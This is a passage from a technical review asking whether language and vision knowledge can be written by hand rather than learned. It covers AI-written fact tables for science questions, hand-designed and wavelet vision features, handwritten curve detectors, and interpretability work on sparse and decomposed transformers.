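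After seeing a score, Claude could revise the weights it had written, so the process involved some fitting to data. That fitting can't have been the main source of the knowledge, though, because two hundred examples are far too few to supply 1,515 patterns. The researchers also altered the task data and reran the code that wrote the weights, and they found no Claude Opus 5.5 model whose weights depended on the labels.

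### Science facts in a table

Ok and Lee tested factual knowledge with ARC, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. They gave three AI writers, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, only ten example questions each and let them design any structure they liked. All three wrote facts or short rules and compiled them into a table that a fixed procedure searches, and none chose a transformer.

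One test question was "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?" The options were hollow bones, larger feet, bigger eyes and longer beaks. Claude's model first replaces each word with a concept, so that "bird", "birds" and "bird's" count as the same thing. It then compares the question and each option with every fact in the table. In simplified form, a fact's support for an option is

(weight of concepts shared with the question) × (weight of concepts shared with the option)

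Rarer concepts have higher weights, and a concept that already appears in the question doesn't count towards an option. One of Claude's facts was "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". With made-up weights of 2 for "bird" and "fly" and 4 for "hollow", "bones" and "beak", this fact's support for the first option is (2 + 2) × (4 + 4) = 32. A fact about a bird's beak shares only "bird" with the question and "beak" with the last option, so its support for that option is 2 × 4 = 8. Because support is the product of the question and option weights, a fact that matches only the question or only the option gets zero.

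In the real model, the fact about hollow bones scored 70, and the best facts for the other options scored between 13 and 22. The model then adds smaller amounts for other matching facts and applies rules for words such as "not" and "except", but most of its accuracy comes from the single best fact. When Ok and Lee kept only that fact for each option, the overall score fell only from 50.8% to 49.1%.

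Claude then revised the model over five versions, with the previous version's accuracy as its only feedback each time. The table shows accuracy on 3,530 questions.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small network trained on 3,358 ARC questions alone | 35.8% | 26.4% | 32.7% |
| Two-layer transformer, weights written by Claude | 40.0% | 28.2% | 36.1% |
| Claude's table, first version | 59.0% | 34.2% | 50.8% |
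| Claude's table, fifth version | 62.6% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Pretrained Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned on ARC | 87.0% | 72.1% | 82.1% |

Guessing gives 25%, and the two OpenAI models reached 47.4% at best. Claude's table clearly beat training from scratch, but that is weak evidence about language, because a network trained on only 3,358 questions had almost no chance to learn any science. Qwen is the better comparison, and it scored 27.7 percentage points higher than Claude's table.

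Ok and Lee also ran an ordinary keyword search over the sentences Claude had written, choosing the option with the best-matching text and using none of Claude's concepts or rules. This search scored 48.4% on the text of the fifth-version tables, while the full tables averaged 54.1%. So about four-fifths of the tables' advantage over guessing came from having the right sentences and matching words, and the rest came from the written procedure for using those sentences.

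In the same control, compiling such facts into a transformer made them less useful. Keyword search over the text for Claude's written transformers scored 44.1%, but the transformers themselves scored 36.1%, probably because of interference. In a related task, Claude had to fit about 2,800 answer words into lists of only 58 numbers, and the overlap between them cut the score from 0.37 to about 0.25.

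More facts would help, but perhaps not much. On 45% of the harder questions, the first version contained a fact linking the question to the right option, but a fact for a wrong option scored higher. Suppose a model's table contains "Metals expand when heated" and nothing about cooling. If asked what happens to a rail as the metal cools, the model would choose "expands", because that fact shares "metal" with the question and "expand" with the option. Someone who understood the sentence would infer the opposite. Ok and Lee acknowledge that none of the written models chains facts in several steps.

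The knowledge also extended little beyond what Claude had set out to cover. On SciQ, another set of science questions at a similar level, the fifth version scored 50.1%. On MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects up to professional level, it scored about 26%. A separate model that Claude wrote specifically for MMLU scored only 31.0%, while Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 52.3%.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

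Multiple-choice questions are easier for a table because the right answer is always among the options. Ok and Lee also asked Claude for models that find or write an answer themselves. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

In the first task, the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage. Claude wrote lists of names, places and other categories, and rules for the kind of answer each question word needs, such as a person for "who". This scored 42.3, compared with 18.8 for returning the sentence with the most words in common with the question and 85.5 for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

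In the second task, the model had to answer a science question in its own words. Claude's model found the stored answer whose typical question looked most similar to the one asked, and output that answer. It scored 19.0, hardly better than the 17.0 scored by a crude search that copied the answer to the most similar of 11,679 training questions. Qwen scored 52.9.

Claude did much better at sorting news articles into four topics. It wrote the weights for four kinds of network using only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words, without seeing any articles. These networks sorted about 84% of articles correctly. A trained network with the same structure needed thousands of labelled articles to match that, and reached between 84% and 87% with 10,000. So for this task, an AI could write down nearly everything a small network would have learned from ordinary training.

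Finally, Ok and Lee asked for a language model that continues text, without naming a test. This is the closest anyone has come to asking an AI to write general language ability by hand, and the results were poor. In one run, Claude wrote 59,000 words of its own text, in effect a tiny training set, and counted which words followed which. In another, it guessed which tests might come up and added a module for each. On news summaries, Claude's two models averaged 13.7 on a measure of overlap with a human summary. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 24.5, and the models that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scored below 2.

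These tests may be somewhat unfair to a model built to predict text, because they don't directly measure how well it does that. But 59,000 words are far too few to supply the word-sequence probabilities that even a crude model of English needs, and none of the writers found a shorter way to express them.

### Why some language tasks were easier to write

In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the algorithmic models usually worked within the first tenth of the revisions. Claude spent the rest of its time shrinking them, from about 3,400 weights on average to about 200. The language models stayed near 190,000 weights and never became exact. This difference in size is what one would expect if crisp algorithms have short descriptions and language doesn't, but Claude may have missed a short description of language.

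Sorting news also takes a lot of knowledge about words, and Claude did it well, so size can't be the whole explanation. That task is easier because each word can contribute separately. "Striker" suggests sport and "shareholder" suggests business, and a model that adds up such clues is usually right. Overlapping clues, like "lake" and "boat" earlier, do little harm if the overlap doesn't change the answer. Sorting questions by type is similar, since one or two words usually determine the type.

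Accuracy dropped when the answer depended on how words relate to one another, as in a paraphrase, or on combining several facts. Those tasks need intermediate results, such as what a sentence claims about whom, which trained networks build over many layers. Claude's language models had only a few stages of rules. Mehta and colleagues call writing deep hierarchies without gradient descent an open problem, and Ok and Lee say that written models learn no representations of their own. Handwritten digits fit the same pattern. There was no known program for recognizing them to compile, and Astra's networks got about 50% right, compared with 82% for simply comparing each image with average digits.

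The evidence for explicitly written knowledge of language is stronger than the strictest argument for learning would predict, but it comes mostly from tasks where a list of words is enough to perform fairly well.

### The writer learned from data

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that Claude and Astra are themselves trained networks. They can state that birds have hollow bones because that fact was in their training data. If so, training still supplied the knowledge, and the AI only transferred it.

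The objection is correct about where the knowledge came from, and one of Mehta and colleagues' checks illustrates this. They had Claude describe each finished model in at most 200 words, then gave the description to a fresh session of Claude and asked it to rebuild the model. The rebuilt language models lost only about 1.4 percentage points on average. But 200 words can't list 400 keyword patterns, let alone 1,515, so the new session had to fill in most of them from what it had learned in training.

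In some systems, the AI writes a program that extracts the knowledge from data instead of writing the knowledge itself. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a language model in which an AI-written program fills 97% of the stored weights without gradient descent, using tables of statistics collected from 31.8 billion tokens of text. Gradient descent then trains a network on top. The resulting model predicts text better than one of the same size without the tables, with a perplexity of 46.4 against 52.1. The AI specified only how to count, so the contents of the tables were fitted to data rather than chosen by anyone.

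Ok and Lee's tables are different because Claude chose each fact and wrote it as a sentence. Defenders of the tables can reply that the form of knowledge matters more than its origin. People also learn from experience, and a chemistry textbook is still a written work even though its author had to learn chemistry. Someone who wants AI systems to be designed mainly needs to know whether a person can read the component, find the part responsible for a mistake, and change that part without disrupting the rest.

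The tables do well on those questions. Checking all 10,897 lines of Claude's fifth version at one line a minute would take about 180 hours. To test whether edits stay local, Ok and Lee removed lines one at a time from the two first-version tables and rebuilt them. On average, each removal changed fewer than one of the 3,530 answers. Most of the changed answers were to questions that shared a word with the missing line, so a reader could often have predicted which answers might change.

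But those advantages depend on the table as well as on readable sentences. When Ok and Lee removed a line from the text behind one of Claude's written transformers, 4.8 answers changed on average. In another, 38% of all answers changed, because the program that built the weights drew a new random code for almost every word whenever the list got shorter. A better program could avoid this fault, but the fault still shows that a readable source file doesn't guarantee a component that people can safely edit.

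The sentences can also mislead reviewers about what the model uses. Claude's table mostly records which concepts a fact contains, and reflects word order only in special cases, such as a solid turning into a liquid. "Owls eat mice" and "Mice eat owls" would therefore produce the same row. A reviewer who approved the first sentence would be approving a row that doesn't record which animal eats the other. This is a milder version of Wentworth's point about labels, since the reviewer can read the matching procedure and discover the problem.

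Even if the reply succeeds, the AI writers wrote down only a small part of what they know. Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model than any of the writers, answers 91.0% of the ARC questions correctly without extra training, while the best table any of them wrote got 54.4%. The writers had most of the missing knowledge and could use it to answer questions, but they couldn't turn it into lines that a simple procedure could use. Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell seems to apply to them too.

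## Whether vision can be built from hand-designed features

The AI writers in the language experiments could say what each entry in their tables meant. A single pixel means little by itself, so a vision system has to turn brightness values into more informative measurements, called visual features. For decades, people designed these features by hand.

### Filters for lines and edges

The simplest designed feature is a filter, a small grid of weights. To apply it, a program lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, and adds up the results. This filter gives a high total for a thin, bright vertical line:

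```
-1   2  -1
-2   4  -2
-1   2  -1
```

Suppose a patch has a line of brightness 200 down the middle and brightness 20 on either side. The top and bottom rows each give −20 + 400 − 20 = 360, and the middle row gives twice that, so the total is 1,440. Other patches give much less.

| Patch | Pixels, row by row | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 20, 200, 20 / 20, 200, 20 / 20, 200, 20 | 1,440 |
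| Diagonal line | 200, 20, 20 / 20, 200, 20 / 20, 20, 200 | 360 |
| Horizontal line | 20, 20, 20 / 200, 200, 200 / 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Plain bright surface | 200 everywhere | 0 |

The grid is a tiny Gabor filter, the best-known kind of hand-designed feature. A Gabor filter multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped curve:

weight at (x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²)) × cos(2πx / λ)

Here x and y are distances from the centre in pixels, λ is the wavelength, and σ determines how quickly the weights fade towards the edges. With λ = 2 and σ ≈ 0.85, the formula gives the grid above divided by 4. A designer can rotate and resize the filter to cover lines of every direction and thickness without looking at any photographs.

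SIFT, which the computer scientist David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes the area around a distinctive point in an image. A program takes a 16-by-16-pixel window, measures the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each pixel, and divides the window into 16 squares. For each square, it adds up the strength of the changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers for the whole window. If the camera moves slightly, most edges stay in the same squares, so the numbers change little.

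Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced a related feature called HOG in 2005 to find pedestrians. It records edge directions on a regular grid that covers the whole person. It then rescales the measurements within each group of neighbouring squares, so that a person in the shade gets roughly the same description as one in sunlight.

Neither feature encodes what pedestrians or buildings look like. Dalal and Triggs trained a classifier on labelled pictures to learn which arrangements of edges belonged to a person. Most "hand-designed" vision systems likewise combined hand-written features with a learned final decision.

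### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Hand-designed features lost their lead in 2012, in a contest based on the ImageNet collection. Entrants could train their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could then name five categories for each new photograph, and it made an error if none was correct.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best entry based on hand-designed features, including SIFT, had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had 15.3%. That figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%. By 2015, much deeper networks had brought the winning error rate below 4%.

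The runner-up in 2012 also learned from the photographs, since its builders trained classifiers on top of the designed features. The contest is therefore strong evidence that learned features were better overall, but it doesn't show that every designed filter was poor. Many filters in AlexNet's first layer resembled Gabor filters. According to *Curve Detectors*, an article about neurons that respond to curves, researchers widely agree that this often happens in trained networks. Training had largely reproduced the old design for the first layer, so AlexNet's advantage probably came from the later layers.

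### Early filters from a formula

Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat developed the scattering network, a convolutional network in which every filter comes from a formula. The filters are wavelets, short waves much like Gabor filters, in several sizes and directions. The network applies them to the image, takes the absolute values of the results, and averages over a region so that small shifts in the image make little difference.

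Dropping the signs keeps positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. If a filter gives 6, −6, 6, −6 along a striped shirt, the average is 0, the same as for a blank wall, but without the signs it is 6. Averaging still loses information, because 12, 0, 12, 0 also averages 6. The network therefore applies a second layer of wavelets before averaging. A simple wavelet that subtracts each number from the next gives 0, 0, 0 for 6, 6, 6, 6 and −12, 12, −12 for 12, 0, 12, 0.

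Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2013), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, tested a two-layer wavelet scattering network on photographs of everyday objects. Its second layer also compared neighbouring directions and sizes. The network did well on varied and cluttered pictures, although none of its filters were learned.

Fixed wavelets are a good substitute for the first learned layer of a convolutional network. *Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) compared networks that began with fixed wavelets and networks that began with a pretrained layer. In both, the first layer stayed unchanged while the later ones were trained. The error rates were similar on two image datasets.

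On ImageNet, a scattering network alone is much less accurate than a trained network, but a hybrid of fixed scattering features and learned layers can match AlexNet. In the hybrid from *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), learned layers process the fixed features of each small region separately, and the last layers combine the regions. Its top prediction was wrong for 43.0% of images, compared with 43.1% for AlexNet, whose eight layers are all learned.

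A test on Caltech-101, a collection with 101 categories of objects, gives an idea of how much each part contributed.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed scattering features | 62.8% |
| After one learned layer | 76.5% |
| After two | 80.1% |
| After three | 82.9% |

The fixed part did most of the work on these fairly easy pictures, and the first learned layer supplied about two-thirds of the improvement.

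*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) describes an even simpler learned part, a single dictionary of patterns that often occur in the fixed features. The network describes each region as a mixture of a few of these patterns, by choosing the amounts that minimise

½ × (size of the part the mixture misses)² + c × (sum of the amounts)

A larger c sets the amounts of more patterns to exactly zero. Gradient descent learned the dictionary and the final classifier together, and the resulting model was more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet.

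A hybrid with more learned layers did much better. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) describes one that feeds the fixed features into a ten-layer ResNet, a newer kind of trained network. With five guesses per photograph, its error rate was 11.4%, compared with 19.9% for AlexNet. It was about as accurate as a fully trained 18-layer ResNet. A network can therefore classify a large collection of photographs well without learning its own edge detectors, but all of these hybrids relied on learned parts to turn the fixed features into accurate answers.

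### Curve detectors written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried hand design several layers further. They studied InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with a family of neurons that respond to curves, each neuron at a different angle. After working out how the network built these neurons, they wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network from scratch.

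Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the work, writes that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its plan has only three steps. Gabor filters combine into rough lines, which combine into clean lines and early curves, which then combine into curves.

At each step, the weights are positive where a piece lies along the shape that the neuron should detect. For a simplified arch detector, let each term below be 1 if a line with that slope is present at that position and 0 otherwise:

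rising at left + flat in middle + falling at right − falling at left − rising at right − 1

An arch scores 3 − 1 = 2. A straight horizontal line matches only the middle term, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A bowl shape scores 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, which relu turns into 0.

The designer can rotate one plan to cover every angle. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces what people have to understand by a factor of about 50.

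Cammarata and colleagues then compared the handwritten neurons with the original ones on artificial curves of many angles and sizes, and the two sets responded similarly. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, putting the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance.

This is good evidence that the handwritten neurons do much the same job as the learned ones, but weaker evidence that handwritten vision can be accurate, because the rest of InceptionV1 was still trained and other neurons may also carry information about curves. Gorton (2024) later found curve detectors in the same network beyond the neurons first studied.

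The handwritten detectors were also less robust to colour and texture than the learned ones. The outline of a green pear on a patterned tablecloth may be a change of colour in one place and a change of texture in another, with hardly any change in brightness. A person could write filters for those cases too, but would then have to decide how to combine them when their outputs conflict. Nanda lists adding colour to the detectors as an open problem.

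The basic plan also appears outside InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an image transformer in which colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and curves and lines into a more complex curve detector. Someone who wrote curve detectors for one kind of network could probably adapt the plan to another.

### Whole classifiers written from pixels

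Cammarata and colleagues used a trained network to see which features were worth writing. Ok and Lee asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write image classifiers without a trained network to consult. The classifiers were for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories such as ships, frogs and horses.

Claude wrote weights for eight kinds of network, including a convolutional network, a transformer, and five simpler designs with named filters for colours and edges. Their accuracy was between 21% and 28%, compared with 10% for guessing. Letting Claude look at 192 labelled pictures per category made little difference. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached just under 30% with the convolutional network.

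In another test, Ok and Lee replaced the pixels with the output of DINOv2, an encoder Meta had trained on a huge number of unlabeled images. The encoder describes each patch of a picture with a list of numbers. Ok and Lee sorted these lists into 256 groups and used the group number as a token, so each picture became a set of tokens.

Claude then looked at five pictures containing each token, named the object in each, and counted the answers. If a token appeared in four pictures of horses and one of a deer, its row in the table would strongly favour "horse". The table had only 2,570 weights and classified 96.1% of the pictures correctly.

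| Input | Written without labels | Trained on 100 labels | Trained on 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, eight networks | 21.6% to 27.0% | 21.5% to 32.9% | 48.6% to 71.0% |
| Groups of similar-looking patches | 19.4% | 31.7% | 58.7% |
| DINOv2 tokens | 96.1% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

The last row by itself would be misleading evidence that vision can be written by hand. With the same tokens, gradient descent needed only 100 labelled pictures to match Claude's table, so nearly all the accuracy came from the encoder. Claude's part was also close to training, since Claude named the objects in more than a thousand pictures and counted them.

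The middle row shows that replacing pixels with tokens isn't enough. For that test, Ok and Lee grouped small patches by how similar their pixels were. This could easily put brown fur and brown earth in the same group, whereas DINOv2 tends to separate patches by what they show. Tokens from another encoder, trained to reconstruct pictures, were no better. Gradient descent reached at most 28.2% with them, even with 10,000 labels.

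Choosing the weights was also difficult. Claude reached 29.7% with the groups of similar patches after seeing 192 pictures per category, and gradient descent reached 58.7% with 45,000 labels. The groups therefore contained useful information that Claude failed to turn into weights. A blue patch near the top of a picture makes an aeroplane slightly more likely and a frog slightly less likely, and a classifier has to get hundreds of such tendencies about right. With DINOv2 tokens, a single clue is often nearly decisive, so rough weights are good enough.

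Claude could evidently recognise the objects, because it named them accurately enough to build the table, but it couldn't write weights that would recognise them from pixels. The rules may have made this harder than necessary, since Claude could not use code to measure anything about the labelled pictures it saw.

### Fourteen computations that predict brain activity

Mehta and colleagues gave an agent far more feedback and the different goal of predicting activity in the human visual cortex. They used brain scans of five people who had looked at 25,052 photographs between them. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote a program that turned each photograph into a list of features. A fixed procedure then measured how well those features predicted the scans, and the agent revised the program 600 times.

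Most of the improvement came in the first nine revisions, when the agent arrived at a textbook model of the earliest stage of vision. This model applies Gabor filters in eight directions and three sizes to colour contrasts as well as brightness, then divides each result by the average activity around it. Halving the contrast of the vertical line in the earlier example would lower its score from 1,440 to 720. If the nearby average also fell from 720 to 360, the result after division would still be 2, so the model would give the same output for the same line in different light.

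The final program has 865 lines and makes 14 kinds of computation. Several of them build on the Gabor filters:

- Contour curvature measures how quickly the direction of an edge changes from place to place.
- Texture boundaries come from applying a second set of filters to the output of the first.
- Channel correlations come from multiplying pairs of features and averaging the products, which records what tends to occur together.

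Another computation estimates the shape of a surface from its shading. Brightness values of 50, 80 and 50 give 50 − 2 × 80 + 50 = −60, and the negative result means brightness peaks in the middle. A peak both across and down suggests a bump, a dip in both directions suggests a pit, and a peak in one direction with a dip in the other suggests a saddle.

Mehta and colleagues tested the finished program on scans of four other people from a separate dataset. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, so 1 would be perfect.

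| Model | Early visual areas | Higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven classical models | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Written program | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Trained AlexNet | About the same as the written program | 0.391 |

Early visual areas respond mainly to simple properties such as edges, while some higher areas respond most to faces or places. In the higher areas, the program closed a little less than half of the gap between the best classical model and AlexNet. It also beat all seven classical models combined, which scored 0.283. Mehta and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the search with three people and tested the result on two others, so the program had not simply adapted to particular brains.

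One part of the system was fitted to data. For each small volume of brain tissue in the scan, the procedure calculated

predicted activity = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₉₉₉₆ × feature 9,996

and it set the weights w from that person's own scans. AlexNet and the classical models received the same treatment, so the comparison is fair. But the agent specified only what to measure, and the scans determined what the measurements implied about each part of the brain. The written program can't name an object in a photograph.

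Mehta and colleagues also generated artificial images that maximise the program's prediction for particular areas. For an area that responds to faces, the image was a skin-coloured blob in the middle. For one that responds to places, it was a lattice of horizontal and vertical lines. Real faces and buildings scored highest among the photographs because they tend to have these properties. The researchers caution that the images don't show that the model represents faces or places as categories.

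### Between curves and objects

Hand-designed features have matched learned ones for edges and come close for simple curves. They capture part of what trained networks do for textures and shading, but have so far failed for objects. The main reason is probably that geometry defines lines and curves exactly. A person can describe an arch in terms of shorter lines and rotate that description to get an arch at another angle, but no similar rule turns a description of a wheel into one of a snout.

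Some features in the later layers of trained networks have a structure that people can understand. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gives the example of a car detector in InceptionV1 that combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, a rule anyone could write by hand. Another neuron detects a dog's head attached to a neck.

As with the legs of a chair, though, the designer would first have to specify windows and wheels in terms of pixels. A wheel seen from the side is a circle, which the designer could build from curves. A wheel at an angle, or half hidden by bodywork, needs a different combination of simpler features, and the designer would also have to decide how much to trust that combination. Olah thinks people could trace a detector back to the pixels, but only with a lot of work.

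The later layers of a trained network are also harder to use as a guide for hand design. Many neurons there respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Someone who wants to copy the network's wheel detector may find it mixed with detectors for other objects.

Written systems have also been shallow. Most of the agent's computations for the visual cortex have only one or two stages, and Mehta and colleagues think this is probably why the program falls behind in the higher visual areas. A trained network can use many layers because gradient descent adjusts them together, whereas a person or agent working upwards from the pixels has to choose each layer before knowing what the next one will need.

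None of this proves that hand design has to stop at curves. Few people have tried to go further, and Nanda's list of open problems includes writing other early circuits by hand. But the hand-written curve detectors came from studying a network that had already learned to detect curves, and the most complete designs available for detecting wheels and faces are also inside trained networks.

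## Whether learned knowledge can be turned into a written component

Researchers studied a network that had learned to detect curves before anyone wrote curve detectors by hand. The same order might work for language. Training would first find the knowledge, and people would then read it out of the weights and rewrite it as a component they understand.

What researchers would need to read out of a trained model depends on what counts as understanding it. In an online discussion, one interpretability researcher wrote that they didn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much, but a basic account of the combustion engine would. The researcher's eventual goal was a sketch of Python code that could talk and that they could write themselves, without a numerical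 optimiser.

Another participant thought they might be satisfied with knowing the principles by which GPT-4 talks, even if they couldn't write a talking machine from scratch. They thought they could perhaps build one that spoke a toy language, but the full ability seemed to have too much structure for anyone to construct from first principles.

A designer who could write the code would have a specification, and could build the component, find the line behind a mistake and change it. Knowing only the principles would help the designer choose a better architecture and predict where it would fail, but training would still be needed to fill in the contents. Similarly, epidemiologists write the equation for an epidemic but estimate β from data.

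A third participant doubted that an illuminating sketch exists. They guessed that something close to one exists but would be disappointing, and that a tremendously complex account might explain a lot to anyone who could take it all in. Another guess was that tiny models that write children's stories would correspond to tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. At 40 characters a line, even 10 megabytes would be 250,000 lines. Programmers maintain software of that size, but someone has usually organised it.

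### Models that convert to Python

One way to get readable code is to let the model learn only things that translate directly into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) reverses Tracr's approach by using gradient descent to find the program and a converter to print it as Python.

In their models, the residual stream is divided into named variables, such as the word or its position, each with its own slots. An attention head has a table that pairs each value of one variable with a single value of another. It finds the nearest position that matches and copies a third variable from there. Gradient descent can't make small adjustments to an all-or-nothing choice, so training starts with a probability for every option and gradually shifts nearly all the probability to one. The converter then selects the most likely option for each choice and translates the resulting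 model into Python code that computes the same function.

Friedman and colleagues tried this on five text tasks. The baseline in the table uses only which words occur.

| Task | Word baseline | Ordinary transformer | Converted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations in news (F1 score, out of 100) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
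| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The readable programs were almost as accurate as the ordinary transformers, but the comparison was easy. The transformers were small and were trained only on each task's data, apart from pretrained word embeddings that the programs also received. On three of the tasks, the word baseline scored within about two points of both the programs and the transformers.

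The program for names has to tell places from organisations, since "Boston" could be the city or its team. One attention head copies a variable from the preceding word, and the program favours "place" if the value is V03. The words with that value include prepositions such as "at" and "In", which often come before a place, but also "Saturday" and "match". Renaming V03 "preposition" would therefore make the code easier to read, but the name would be inaccurate, which is Wentworth's objection to labels in a real program.

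Readable code can also be poorly designed. The best program for reversing a string of up to eight characters had 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning. A person would use three steps: find the string's length, subtract the current position, and copy the character at the resulting position. A sorting program relied partly on rough heuristics, such as looking for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. With longer strings and more symbols, the programs scored more than 50 points below ordinary transformers in the hardest case.

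Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training procedure, because it failed to find exact solutions that existed. On a harder version of the reversal task, training from a random start reached about 24% accuracy. When they set the attention patterns and each part's inputs by hand, training found the subtraction, and three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%.

Apart from that experiment, these programs are not hand-specified in any of the four senses distinguished at the start. People designed the form a rule could take, but gradient descent determined the rules and the groups of words.

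### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary parts of a transformer but removed most of the connections between them. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

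The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They removed parts of the model by fixing each one at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron responded and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. A person who reads this description could write a circuit that does the same, so the stricter standard of understanding can be met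 for this one behaviour.

The circuit for closing nested lists gives better evidence of understanding, because it let the researchers predict mistakes. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 0.15 and there are ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. But if a nested list runs to 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model closes one bracket too few. A stray opening bracket in a comment can raise the average enough that the model closes one bracket too many on a flat list. The real model made both mistakes, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

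Someone who wanted to match brackets would have no reason to copy this circuit, though, because the program that Lindner and colleagues compiled keeps an exact running count, which doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. The other circuit read by hand tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Programmers can already write exact procedures for such tasks, so reading them out of a network adds little to what they could specify. The results are good evidence that people can read crisp procedures in a trained network, but they provide very little evidence about word meanings.

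Sparser models also predict text worse at a given size, and Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models with the same ability. They had trouble growing the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose the three they read because those looked simple. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

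*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights, in models trained on code and on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had individual explanations, far more than in an ordinary model. These explanations make the model easier to read, but they are closer to a list of its parts than to an account of how the parts work together.

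### Taking apart a finished model

If sparse models are too expensive to train, researchers can try to simplify one that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a model's weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist partly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

The inputs now connect to the outputs through intermediate units instead of directly. Each unit reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if three inputs affect three outputs in the same proportions, one unit with six connections can replace nine weights.

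Replacing a single matrix in GPT-2 Small raised the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%, and the solver needed only 16,384 tokens of text. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, the errors accumulated and perplexity reached about 49. Fine-tuning the remaining weights lowered it to 31, about the same as that of a sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text.

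They then looked for the units behind four behaviours: choosing a year later than a given one, working out who receives an object, completing a function's documentation, and choosing "he" or "she". Their method needed fewer connections than rival methods to preserve each behaviour. They examined six of the most important units for the year task, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. This finding is plausible but far from a procedure that someone could write down, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit has one meaning or works independently.

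Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model with 67 million weights into simple parts, which they trained to add up to the original weights. Each part detects one pattern in a matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. The training favoured parts that the model could do without most of the time. After training, about 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed 205 of them for a typical token.

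With every part switched on, perplexity was 15.2, against 15.0 for the original model. With only the parts the method scored as important for each token, perplexity rose to between 19 and 20.5, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. So the parts that explain a given prediction leave out much of what the model gained after that point.

Explaining how the model predicts a closing bracket can take many more parts when the explanation has to pass a stricter test. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. Fourteen parts are enough to predict ">" if all the others are switched off. But an explanation should also hold when some of the supposedly irrelevant parts stay on, and this one failed when an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination. A circuit chosen to pass that test for a nearly identical prediction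 had 162 parts. The researchers could describe what most of the parts they examined respond to, but there was one they could not work out.

Their attempt to edit the model comes closest to reading knowledge out and rewriting it. They found a part of the model that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever to a colon elsewhere. They kept the pattern it detects and replaced the pattern it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.
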